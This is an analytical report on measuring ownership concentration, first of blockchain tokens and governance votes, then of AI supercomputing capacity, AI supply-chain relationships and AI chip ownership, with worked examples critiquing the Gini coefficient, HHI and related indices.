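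Closer comparisons depend more on how many addresses are counted. By both indices, Bitcoin Cash, which split from Bitcoin in 2017, looks more concentrated than Bitcoin among the top 30 addresses but less concentrated among the top 100. For all 14 assets, a longer list also raises both the Gini coefficient and the Nakamoto coefficient, so holdings look more unequal by the first and less concentrated by the second. The Nakamoto coefficient rises because it counts the addresses needed to reach half of the listed addresses' total holdings, and that total grows with the list. Bitcoin's Nakamoto coefficient of 18.1 therefore means that about 18 addresses have half of the top 100's bitcoins, which is much less than half of all bitcoins.

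A cut-off can also reverse a trend. In *SoK*, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies that measure blockchain decentralisation and recalculated Bitcoin's monthly Gini coefficient under seven rules for whom to include. The series for the top 1,000 holders and the series for all holders have a rank correlation of −0.93, so in months when inequality was relatively high among all holders, it was usually low among the top 1,000. The series for the top 100 and the top 1,000 are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.17. Seven of the 20 studies had used such a top-ranked list, often without explaining its length. When Ovezik and colleagues left out only holders with too little to pay a transaction fee, the trend almost exactly matched that of the full list. They recommend this rule for token holdings because it removes only people who can't use their tokens.

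In *How Decentralized Is the Governance of Blockchain-Based Finance?*, Jensen, von Wachter and Ross (2021) left out addresses for a different reason. They studied governance tokens, which let holders vote on how a financial application should work, and wanted to know who could vote on 31 October 2020. They therefore excluded tokens locked until a later date, addresses that nobody can access, exchanges, programs that cannot vote, and balances worth less than the cost of a vote.

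| Application | Addresses | Addresses removed | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer | 21,362 | 86 | 90% |
| Compound | 64,823 | 132 | 61% |
| Uniswap | 98,100 | 120 | 90% |
| Yearn Finance | 12,766 | 28 | 42% |

For Uniswap, the exclusions removed about one in 800 addresses and nine tenths of the tokens. The remaining tokens were still concentrated, with fewer than 100 addresses holding 51% of them in each application. These figures describe who could vote on one day, which changes as locks expire and locked tokens become votes. Excluding exchanges also relies on the assumption that they never vote with their customers' tokens.

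### Addresses and owners

*Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) reports that there were 896 million Bitcoin addresses by June 2021 and that a single entity could control tens of millions of them. The standard method groups addresses that fund the same transaction, because whoever signed it must have had the keys to all of them and so probably owns them all. This method fails to link the addresses of people who take care never to combine them. Researchers can also use tags, public clues that link an address to a known company. Makarov and Schoar assembled such information on 1,043 entities, including 393 exchanges.

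Fourteen of the 20 studies in the review by Ovezik and colleagues did not group addresses. When the reviewers grouped Bitcoin addresses by tag, the HHI was higher than for ungrouped addresses from 2016 onwards. Grouping addresses always raises the HHI, just as merging two firms does.

Splitting one person's holdings across several addresses can raise or lower the Gini coefficient. Yaish and colleagues consider two people with 10 coins each, one of whom divides the coins between two addresses, so that the ledger shows balances of 10, 9 and 1. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.30, though neither person's wealth has changed. The HHI falls from 0.50 to 0.455.

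They also prove that no index satisfying the transfer principle can be immune to split identities. Suppose one person owns everything. The ledger might show two addresses with half each, or one with 90% and another with 10%. An immune index must give both cases the same value because the same person owns all the addresses, but under the transfer principle the second case must count as more unequal. The only immune indices depend only on the total amount held, so they give an equal division and a monopoly the same value.

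The opposite problem arises when a custodian holds many people's coins at one address. At the end of 2020, 2,258 addresses had at least 1,000 bitcoins each and together held 7.9 million, almost half of all bitcoins in circulation. Such figures, which people often cite as proof of extreme concentration, include coins that intermediaries hold for their customers. Makarov and Schoar traced the origin of the coins at each address and checked whether the trail led to an active exchange or online wallet. They attributed 1,154 of the addresses to intermediaries and 1,013 to individuals. In total, intermediaries held 5.5 million bitcoins.

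Individual holdings were still very concentrated after this correction. Individuals held 8.5 million bitcoins, of which the top 1,000 investors held about 3 million, or 35%, and the top 10,000 held more than 5 million, or about 60%. The list is more reliable for large holders than for small ones, because it leaves out people with less than one bitcoin and includes unidentified holders of 1 to 1,000 bitcoins only if they had been inactive throughout 2020.

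Even the largest holders' total is uncertain. Bitcoin's inventor owns more than a million early bitcoins, held at about 20,000 addresses that Makarov and Schoar counted as separate people. Counting these addresses as one person would raise the top 1,000 holders' total from about 3 million bitcoins to 4 million, or 47% of all bitcoins held by individuals.

In slides from 2022, Makarov and Schoar compared the 10,000 largest Bitcoin holders with an outside estimate of 71 million holders in total. By that estimate, 0.014% of holders had 26% of the coins, while the richest 0.1% of American households had about 16% of household wealth. The 71 million presumably include exchange customers, but the 10,000 do not. The top group therefore leaves out customers with large balances at exchanges, so the true share of the top 10,000 could be higher.

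*No, Bitcoin Ownership is not Highly Concentrated*, a post by the data company Glassnode, disputed a Bloomberg report that 2% of accounts controlled 95% of Bitcoin. After grouping addresses into entities and treating exchanges and miners separately, Glassnode estimated that 2% of entities controlled 71.5% in January 2021. It expects the true distribution to be more even still, because some of the large entities are custodians, such as Grayscale, which held about 650,000 bitcoins for many investors.

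Makarov and Schoar expect the error in their figures to go the other way, because several of the largest addresses may have the same owner. Neither analysis shows which error is larger. The two sources also give different figures for custodians' holdings. Glassnode put 2.3 million bitcoins on exchanges, while Makarov and Schoar's 5.5 million covers a broader group of intermediaries, including online wallets and some large clusters that they couldn't identify.

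### Holders who want little

Perfect data on ownership wouldn't explain why most holders have so little. In *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient*, Buterin points out that an average person with $15 in ordinary money is poor, but someone with $15 in cryptocurrency probably once opened a wallet for fun. People spend most of their time and money in the country where they live, so unequal wealth there means unequal resources. In an online community, unequal holdings also reflect unequal interest, which Buterin considers healthy.

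A high Gini coefficient for a token is therefore weak evidence of hardship. Buterin worries more about concentrated power, especially when tokens give their holders votes, and prefers to measure it with indices such as the HHI.

His argument doesn't show that any particular small holder is a dabbler. Someone who arrived after the price had multiplied may want more coins but be unable to afford them, and the ledger doesn't distinguish that person from a dabbler. The argument also doesn't justify the concentration at the top. If 1,000 investors have 3 million bitcoins, their power over the market is the same whether everyone else is poor or uninterested.

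### From holdings to control

Ownership was one of six subsystems that Srinivasan and Lee examined for Bitcoin and Ethereum. The others were miners, measured by their rewards over a day; the software that users run; developers, by the number of changes they made to the code; exchanges, by trading volume; and the countries where the network's computers are. Srinivasan and Lee first judged each blockchain by the subsystem with the highest Gini coefficient, which was software for both, at 0.92. On Ethereum, 76% of users ran one program and 16% ran another. If software is left out because reliance on one program isn't considered a weakness, Bitcoin's highest coefficient is 0.84, for countries.

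Srinivasan and Lee then pointed out that this method can misidentify the weakest part of a system. Suppose a system has 1,000 exchanges with a Gini coefficient of 0.8 and 10 miners with a coefficient of 0.7. The exchanges look like the weak point, but an attacker might have to compromise 57 exchanges or only 3 miners. The small-population correction raises the miners' coefficient only to 0.78, still below the exchanges'. The Nakamoto coefficient directly counts how many exchanges or miners an attacker would have to compromise, and it avoids the arbitrary cut-off for small balances. Both blockchains scored 1 on it, because most users of each ran a single program.

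In *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, a reply on his blog, Harding objected to the data, the threshold and the choice of subsystems. On the data, he noted that miners decide whether to identify themselves, exchanges have published fake volumes, and users can report false software versions. He would like these things to become harder to measure, because anonymous miners are harder to attack.

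He objected to the threshold because a miner with less than half of the computing power can still do damage by reversing a recent payment, at some cost. He judged payments with six confirmations quite safe if no miner has more than 10% of the power, and payments with one confirmation fairly safe if none has more than 1%. Srinivasan and Lee allow the threshold to be changed, which partly answers this objection.

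Harding's point about software is more damaging. He saw a shared program as a protection, because a bug might make two programs apply the rules slightly differently and split the network. If he is right, a higher Nakamoto coefficient for software could mean a less secure Bitcoin.

*Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* criticises the Nakamoto coefficient for ignoring everyone outside the group that makes up the majority. The study removed that group from each day's data and recalculated the indices for those who remained. The correlation between the values before and after removal was 0.71 to 1.00 for Shannon entropy and about 0 to 0.97 for the Nakamoto coefficient. In some cases, therefore, the coefficient did not predict how concentrated the system would be if its largest participants failed.

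For this reason, the study's preferred measure is entropy, in bits. Three bits correspond to 8 equal holders, and each further bit doubles that number. Across seven blockchain ecosystems and more than 15 years of data, most of the subsystems it examined became less concentrated, although Bitcoin's block production has become more concentrated since late 2021. The entropy of trading volume across exchanges stayed between 2.24 and 3.48 bits, equivalent to about 5 to 11 exchanges of the same size, even as new ones opened.

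Governance tokens quickly settled at 3 to 4.5 bits, equivalent to about 8 to 23 equal holders, whether projects had first given them to early users, founders or investors. Jensen and colleagues reached a conflicting conclusion from four applications. Uniswap, which had reserved 15% of its tokens for past users, had the lowest Gini coefficient and the highest Nakamoto coefficient, which they attributed to the initial allocation. But they measured holdings within five months of each launch, too early to tell whether the difference would last.

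Ovezik and colleagues reject entropy for measuring control because it can be arbitrarily high even when one party has a majority. If one holder has 51% and a million others share the rest equally, entropy is 10.8 bits, the same as for about 1,740 equal holders. The effective number of holders based on the HHI is 3.8. For block production, they recommend the HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient.

This disagreement is partly about purpose. In a vote, a majority can impose its will, and entropy can hide whether a few participants hold that majority. Trading volume has no such threshold, so the whole distribution matters more. Both studies found that counting participants isn't enough. In *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, the correlation between the number of block producers and entropy is 0.99 for Ronin, where a company decides who may take part, but only 0.29 for Bitcoin.

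### Token stakes in a market for AI work

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for AI work. It consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of task, such as answering prompts. Miners do the work and validators score it. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the TAO that it and its backers have locked up. Until February 2025, miners received 41% of new tokens, validators and their backers another 41%, and the subnet's creator 18%.

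For *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) collected 6.7 million daily records covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets over almost two years. Both work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. The average Gini coefficient was 0.98 for stakes and 0.76 for rewards.

Lui and Sun describe the stakes as extremely skewed, but their average HHI is 0.14, the same as if about seven holders had equal stakes. A market with that HHI is unconcentrated by the US antitrust cut-offs they list. The stakes look much more skewed by the Gini coefficient because it also reflects the many wallets with very little stake.

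Their estimates of how easily a group could seize control have a similar weakness. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. That could mean one wallet in a subnet of 200 or 99 wallets in a subnet of 10,000, where the holders would be much harder to organise.

Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets, compared with about 0.50 between performance and reward. For miners, reward had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake and 0.10 to 0.30 with performance.

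These numbers are less clear evidence than they appear to be. Under the rules, validators earn rewards according to their stake, which includes other people's tokens, so a large validator may be sharing its reward with many backers. For miners, the payment formula in the study's appendix uses the stakes of the validators who score them, not their own. Successful miners may simply have kept more of their earnings in the network. The performance measure is also imperfect because it records how far validators agree about a miner's work.

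Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile. In their simulations this raised the proportion of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap by dividing a stake among several wallets. The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before an upgrade changed how Bittensor values its subnets, so the results describe the older system.

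### Lists of holders outside blockchains

These problems also occur outside blockchains. Subsidiaries can hide a common owner, and a bank can be recorded as the holder of assets that belong to thousands of customers. As with addresses, hidden common owners make the HHI too low and custodians make it too high, while the Gini coefficient can be too high or too low.

If an analyst can't divide a custodian's assets among its customers, a range is better than a single figure. Makarov and Schoar assigned 5.5 million bitcoins to intermediaries and 8.5 million to individuals. If the intermediaries' customers are all small, the 1,000 largest owners have 3 million of the combined 14 million, or 21%. If those 1,000 people also own everything at the intermediaries, they have 61%. Information about a few of the largest customers could narrow the range considerably.

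A cut-off is easier to defend when it follows from a question, such as who can vote, than when it is a round number. If only a round number is available, publishing results for two or three cut-offs will show whether the ranking depends on which one is used, as it does for Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash.

An analyst needs evidence from outside the list to interpret small holdings. A company with few AI chips may have no use for more, or it may have tried to buy more and failed. Orders, waiting lists and prices can help distinguish the two.

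How much power a holding gives its owner depends on rules that no index of holdings measures. If Bittensor gave every validator an equal say, its largest stakeholders would lose much of their influence, but the Gini coefficient and HHI of stakes would not change.

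## Inequality indices already computed for countries and AI suppliers

Two recent studies come close to measuring the concentration of AI compute. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) measures how unequally countries share supercomputing capacity. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar measurement for companies and their business relationships. Neither measures who owns or uses AI chips, but both had to choose a population and decide what counts as a holding.

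### Supercomputers by country

Bianchini and colleagues studied whether access to computing power is associated with scientific breakthroughs. They estimated each country's capacity by adding up the peak speeds of its machines on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published since 1993. This gave them totals for 56 countries over more than 30 years.

In 2023, the top four countries had 74% of both the listed machines and the total capacity. The top 5% of countries had 65% of the capacity, up from 58% in 1993. Bianchini and colleagues conclude that capacity continues to accumulate in a small group of countries, even though more countries now have a machine on the list.

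The rise from 58% to 65% may be partly due to the longer list of countries. Five percent of 56 countries is about three. Fewer countries had a listed machine in 1993, and the study does not specify whether the earlier figure covers 5% of that shorter list. Suppose 20 countries have machines, and the top three have 58%, 4% and 3% of the capacity. The top 5% is one country, with 58%. If 40 more countries then acquire tiny machines, the top 5% becomes three countries, with 65%, even though none of the three has gained capacity.

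The 2023 figures are more useful because they roughly determine the HHI. If the top three countries had 65% and the top four had 74%, the fourth had 9% and no lower-ranked country had more. The HHI must then be between 0.15 and 0.27, the same concentration as between 3.7 and 6.7 countries with equal shares.

Bianchini and colleagues tracked inequality from 1995 to 2024 with the mean log deviation because it is sensitive to countries with modest capacity. The index can't handle zeros, so it covers only countries that already have a machine on the list. A country enters the calculation when it gets its first listed machine, probably near the bottom of the distribution.

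This can make the index rise when capacity spreads. Suppose two countries have 10 units each and a third has none, so the mean log deviation for the two owners is 0. If the third country acquires 1 unit, it enters the calculation, and the index rises to 0.41. Calculated over all three countries, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.33 to 0.29 and the HHI from 0.50 to 0.46. A rise in the mean log deviation while new countries are joining the list is therefore weak evidence that capacity is becoming more concentrated.

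### AI supercomputers and the Top500

The Top500 misses most commercial AI clusters because owners submit their machines voluntarily, and cloud companies rarely do. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), submitting requires running the LINPACK benchmark, which takes the machine and its engineers away from more valuable work, and it reveals the company's capacity to competitors. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions.

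The list also measures the wrong kind of speed for AI, because LINPACK uses 64-bit arithmetic and AI mostly needs numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK results. If they were the only two machines in the world, Eagle would have 56% of the capacity by LINPACK but 87% in 8-bit operations, because Fugaku has no GPUs or similar chips.

Pilz and colleagues therefore built their own dataset. They searched company announcements, news, the Top500 and records of large training runs for systems with AI chips, and kept those with at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019, so a list that misses commercial machines has become increasingly unrepresentative.

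With shares of 75% and 15%, the HHI is at least 0.585 and the effective number of countries is about 1.7, far below the range for the Top500. The Gini coefficient depends on how many other countries are included. If eight countries share the remaining 10% equally, the Gini is 0.76 across those eight and the top two, and 0.99 across all 193 UN members.

Bianchini and colleagues cite the 75% and 15% as shares of global AI supercomputing power, but the figures are shares of a dataset that covers an estimated 10–20% of that power. Coverage also varies a great deal. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 43% of Meta's chips, about 5% of Google's Nvidia H100s and none of Apple's, so they published shares for countries and sectors but not for individual companies. They also warn that adding a single system can noticeably change the distribution. In their data, China's share appears to reach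 about 40% at the start of 2022, but they are unsure whether it really did.

Uneven coverage could substantially change the estimated gap between the United States and China. Suppose the dataset includes 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's. The true shares would be roughly 63% for the United States and 25% for China. If the American and Chinese coverage rates were swapped, the shares would be roughly 84% and 8%. The United States has a large lead in both cases, but the ratio could be less than 3 to 1 or as much as 10 to 1. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with an outside estimate, which implied coverage of 10–20% in each year from 2020 to 2024. They found no reliable national total for any other country.

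The gap between the United States and China also depends on the unit. Their shares of 75% and 15% are based on 16-bit speed, a ratio of 5 to 1. Measured in H100e, the dataset has 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union, a US-to-China ratio of 7.7 to 1. For chips without 8-bit support, Pilz and colleagues divided the speed at the lowest available precision by the H100's 8-bit speed, so a chip that matches the H100's 16-bit speed but lacks 8-bit support counts as half an H100. The Chinese systems had more 16-bit speed per H100e than the American ones, which suggests that more of their chips lacked 8-bit support.

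### Where the chips are and whose they are

Pilz and colleagues assigned each system to the country where it is located. They note that location does not determine who owns a system, because the owner may be headquartered abroad, or who can use it, because many systems are available through cloud services. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a web summary of the same research, blurs this distinction by describing the United States as "owning" about 75% of the computing power in the dataset, where the paper uses "hosts".

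Suppose country A's firms own 60 units of compute, 40 at home and 20 in country B. Country B's firms own none. Country C has 20 units, all owned by its own firms.

| | By location | By nationality of owner |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 75% |
| Country B | 25% | 0% |
| Country C | 25% | 25% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| HHI | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Effective number | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The two columns reflect different kinds of government power. Country B can tax or inspect the data centre on its territory, or cut off its electricity, while Country A can give orders to the company that owns it. An analyst who wants to know which governments could stop a training run needs both columns, because either government might be able to.

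*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses a simpler division, taken from Lehdonvirta and colleagues. "Compute North" countries have priority access to advanced AI chips and legal authority over them, while "Compute South" countries have to rent from the North. Country B doesn't fit well in either group, because it has legal authority over 20 units but its firms may have to rent them from a foreign company like anyone else.

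Irwin and colleagues also propose a tax on text tokens that governments would collect where people use a model rather than where it runs. A government could then raise revenue from AI without hosting or owning chips. Predicting who would benefit from the tax requires data on how customers are distributed across countries, which the table does not include.

A country that owns chips at home is still not fully independent. Pilz and colleagues note that France, Saudi Arabia and other countries have begun to invest in their own AI infrastructure, but that the United States could block their access to chips because it controls much of the supply chain. An index of countries by chip ownership would not measure this dependence.

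### Companies by business relationship

Cen and colleagues used public documents to map the suppliers, customers and investors of AI companies. They started with 36 model providers and searched Google for each name together with words such as "partnership" or "investment", month by month from November 2022. A language model then read the pages and listed the pairs of organisations that had a relationship, the type of relationship, who supplied whom, and whether it was established or only proposed. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found one with the wrong status, and could not check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

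Merging different names for the same organisation and dropping those that appeared fewer than three times left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships. The concentration indices use only established relationships between companies, divided into overlapping slices.

| Slice | HHI | Effective number | Gini coefficient | Share of top 10% | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute and hardware | 0.054 | 18.4 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 740 |
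| AI models | 0.036 | 27.6 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 1,204 |
| AI data | 0.026 | 38.2 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 559 |
| Provision of goods or services | 0.025 | 39.7 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 1,705 |
| All relationships | 0.020 | 51.0 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 3,677 |
| Investment | 0.012 | 83.1 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 2,020 |

Compute and hardware are the most concentrated on every index, followed by models. The rankings of the other slices differ between indices. AI data has the lowest Gini coefficient of all the slices but the third-highest HHI, partly because it has only 559 companies, compared with 2,020 for investment.

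These calculations use a company's share of relationships, which is very different from its share of sales or capacity. Each relationship has the same weight regardless of its size. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 commitment to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services counts no more than a small software contract.

The researchers also counted a relationship once for each month in which the press reported on it, so a partnership reported in ten different months counts ten times. Microsoft and OpenAI had an investment relationship in 48 months, a partnership in 47 and a supply relationship in 39, so this pair alone contributes at least 134 relationships to the full network. Famous companies therefore gain share simply because journalists keep writing about them.

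Such an index can be far below the concentration of the actual market, as the example of Nvidia shows. An HHI of 0.054 means that no company can have more than 23% of the compute and hardware slice, since a larger share would by itself produce a higher HHI. Yet according to estimates cited by the OECD, Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI, which implies an HHI of at least 0.64 and an effective number below 1.6. The slice covers more than GPUs, but part of the difference comes from the method. If both parties to a relationship get credit for it, a monopolist that supplies 100 customers once each has only half of the credits, and the HHI is about 0.25 instead of 1. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure market strength, and they expect revenue shares to show higher concentration.

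The search adds a bias in the other direction, making the list look more unequal than the industry, especially by the Gini coefficient. The researchers searched for 36 companies by name and found the rest only in documents about those 36, so a chip supplier with many customers outside this group may appear to have very few. Cen and colleagues suggest that coverage of model companies is fairly good because the slice's effective number, 27.6, is below 36. But the effective number would also be low if the press wrote mainly about a few of the 36, even if the search had missed many relationships.

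Common ownership is a further problem, as it is with blockchain addresses. The researchers merged Google, Alphabet and DeepMind into one company, but they list X and xAI as one of the pairs with the most persistent relationships. xAI bought X in March 2025, so a count of independent companies would exclude that relationship after the purchase.

### Rising inequality with falling concentration

Cen and colleagues also calculated the indices for every three months from December 2022 to June 2026. They report that the Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% rose after an initial fall in 2023, and that 1/HHI also rose. They conclude that concentration is increasing even as more companies join the network.

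The third index contradicts this conclusion. The paper explains elsewhere that a higher 1/HHI means relationships are more evenly spread. If 1/HHI rose, the HHI fell, and the network became less concentrated by that measure.

All three indices can rise together when many small companies enter. For example, suppose two companies have 30 relationships each and eight have 5 each. All ten then double their relationships, and 90 newcomers arrive with one relationship each.

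| Measure | Before: 10 companies | After: 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Share of top 10% | 30% | 69% |
| Share of top two | 60% | 41% |
| HHI | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Effective number | 5.0 | 10.4 |

The Gini coefficient rises because most companies now have very little. The share of the top 10% rises because that group now contains ten companies instead of one. But the two largest companies now have a smaller share of the total, and the effective number of companies has doubled.

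Something like this probably happened in the real network, where the number of companies grew steadily and jumped between late 2024 and early 2025. Cen and colleagues suggest that activity is growing faster among the largest companies than among those on the fringe, but their three indices don't establish that. In the example, the newcomers go from having none of the relationships to having 31%. The combined share of a fixed number of companies, such as the top five in each quarter, would be a better test.

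### Suppliers that everyone shares

Even perfect data on each AI developer's share of compute would not show how much the developers depend on the same suppliers. Suppose four developers each have 25% of the compute. Two use only Nvidia chips, one uses Google's and one uses Amazon's, and a single manufacturer makes all the chips.

| Level | Shares | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 4 |
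| Chip designers | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.375 | 2.7 |
| Manufacturers | 100% | 1 | 1 |

If the manufacturer's factories stopped, the installed chips would keep working, but none of the developers could expand. Each would still have 25% of the compute, so neither the Gini coefficient nor the HHI for developers would change. The example is close to reality, because TSMC's management has said that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technologies. Srinivasan and Lee judge a blockchain by the subsystem with the lowest Nakamoto coefficient, which in this example would be chip manufacturing.

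Cen and colleagues ranked the organisations in their network with SpringRank, which gives high scores to those that supply others and low scores to those that mostly buy. The method can handle loops, such as Microsoft supplying computing power to OpenAI while OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft. Among organisations with at least 50 recorded relationships, TSMC had the highest score, followed by Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom, which all provide chips or computing infrastructure. Government bodies and corporate customers such as Uber and Salesforce had the lowest scores.

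SpringRank shows a company's position in the supply chain, not how much others depend on it. Groq and GMI Cloud rank above Nvidia, but either would be far easier for the industry to replace. Link counts don't measure dependence well either. Cen and colleagues divided the compute and hardware slice into clusters of closely connected organisations and counted each organisation's links to other clusters. Nvidia had 165 and AMD had 48, while TSMC was only eighth with 27. TSMC has few links because it sells to a small number of chip designers, but nearly every AI chip depends on one of those links.

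Measuring dependence requires knowing what fraction of each developer's chips comes from each supplier and how long it would take to find a replacement. The same questions apply further up the supply chain. Pilz and colleagues report that China's attempts to make its own AI chips have suffered because it cannot buy or build the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes those machines and sells them to TSMC, but it is not among the six highest-ranked suppliers, possibly because the search began with model providers and found fewer documents about companies so far upstream.

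## Who owns the AI chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so the best list of owners, Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset, is an estimate. It covers 2022 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much less is known about who owns the other 29%, and this gap in knowledge affects the Gini coefficient a great deal but the HHI hardly at all.

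### From vendors' revenue to owners

The estimate starts with the revenue from AI chips and servers that Nvidia reports every quarter. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip models, relying mostly on Nvidia's comments to investors, and uses estimated prices to work out how many of each model Nvidia sold. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs, its two latest generations.

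Epoch AI next assigns the chips to buyers, using analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's data-centre revenue among companies. It then adjusts the shares to fit what Nvidia has repeatedly told investors, that its largest cloud customers account for about half of that revenue. For 2025 it assigns about 21% to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. These shares add up to more than half because Nvidia's figure often leaves out Meta, which has no cloud business.

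Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, which is hard to believe during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate for 2025 to 13%.

Large buyers also get discounts, so their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue. Suppose most customers pay a price P and hyperscalers, with a fraction h of the market, pay P(1 − d). The average price is P(1 − hd). Dividing this by the hyperscalers' price shows how many more chips they get per dollar than the average price implies:

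factor = (1 − hd)/(1 − d).

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

Other vendors' chips are easier to assign. Epoch AI attributes all of Google's in-house chips (TPUs) to Google through 2025, all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies. For AMD, it relies mainly on one research firm's estimates for 2024, which put Meta's share of the main chip's sales at about half and Microsoft's at 30%.

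For two owners, Epoch AI works from data centres instead of sales. It counts the chips in xAI's Colossus 1 and 2, and it estimates the fleet of CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI), from its electricity capacity. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. In 2025 it disclosed only the megawatts, so Epoch AI divided them by the estimated power needs of the newer chips. At plausible rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

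Finally, Epoch AI converts everything to H100e and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. The median is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound the interval. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, most intervals in the sales data behind the ownership estimates span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia figures and least confident in the Trainium figures.

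Two companies' intervals can overlap even when one company certainly owns more. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 18 million H100e, of which company A bought 20% and company B bought 13%. Then A has between 2.0 and 3.6 million and B has between 1.3 and 2.3 million. These ranges overlap, but A owns more in every run of the simulation because each run uses the same total for both companies. Epoch AI warns readers about this problem with comparing intervals.

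### The largest owners

Google is the largest owner of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of that, with an uncertainty interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, a little over 10% of the roughly 20 million worldwide.

That leaves about 34.5% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which the purchase shares above can roughly split. Nvidia chips make up about 14 million of the 20 million H100e. Microsoft's 21% of the Nvidia chips is about 15% of the world total, Oracle's 7–8% is about 5%, and Amazon's 9% plus its Trainium2 chips is about 11%. Discounts and AMD chips account for some of the rest, so the table rounds the three shares up to total about 34.5%.

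| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft (rough split) | 3.4 | 17% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% |
| Amazon (rough split) | 2.3 | 11.5% |
| Oracle (rough split) | 1.2 | 6% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.7% |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 0.12 | 0.6% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 | about 16% |

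"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller neoclouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, along with research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. It also includes most "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing projects backed by governments outside the United States. Sales to these projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but companies own most of the projects.

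The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% to 71% while the total stock was growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025 alone. For their share to rise that much, the hyperscalers must have acquired between 72% and 75% of the compute sold after early 2024.

The same growth quickly makes the figures outdated. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its 71% estimate because the data were not final. Sales figures are more recent. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That equals 40% of all the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025, though not all of the new chips were for Google.

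World computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it does so again in 2026, the five hyperscalers' share will fall to 64% if they buy 60% of the new compute, or rise to 77% if they buy 80%. Nvidia said that other customers led its data-centre growth in the quarter ending January 2026, which is some evidence for a fall.

### Why the published shares differ

The current estimate of the five hyperscalers' share is 71%, up from 63%. The dataset's launch post, from 6 April 2026, gave their share as over 70%. Epoch AI's newsletter gave it as about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024.

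An accounting error probably explains most of the gap. On 15 April, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". This had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. If the five hyperscalers own 14.2 million H100e, they have 68% of the inflated total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20 million.

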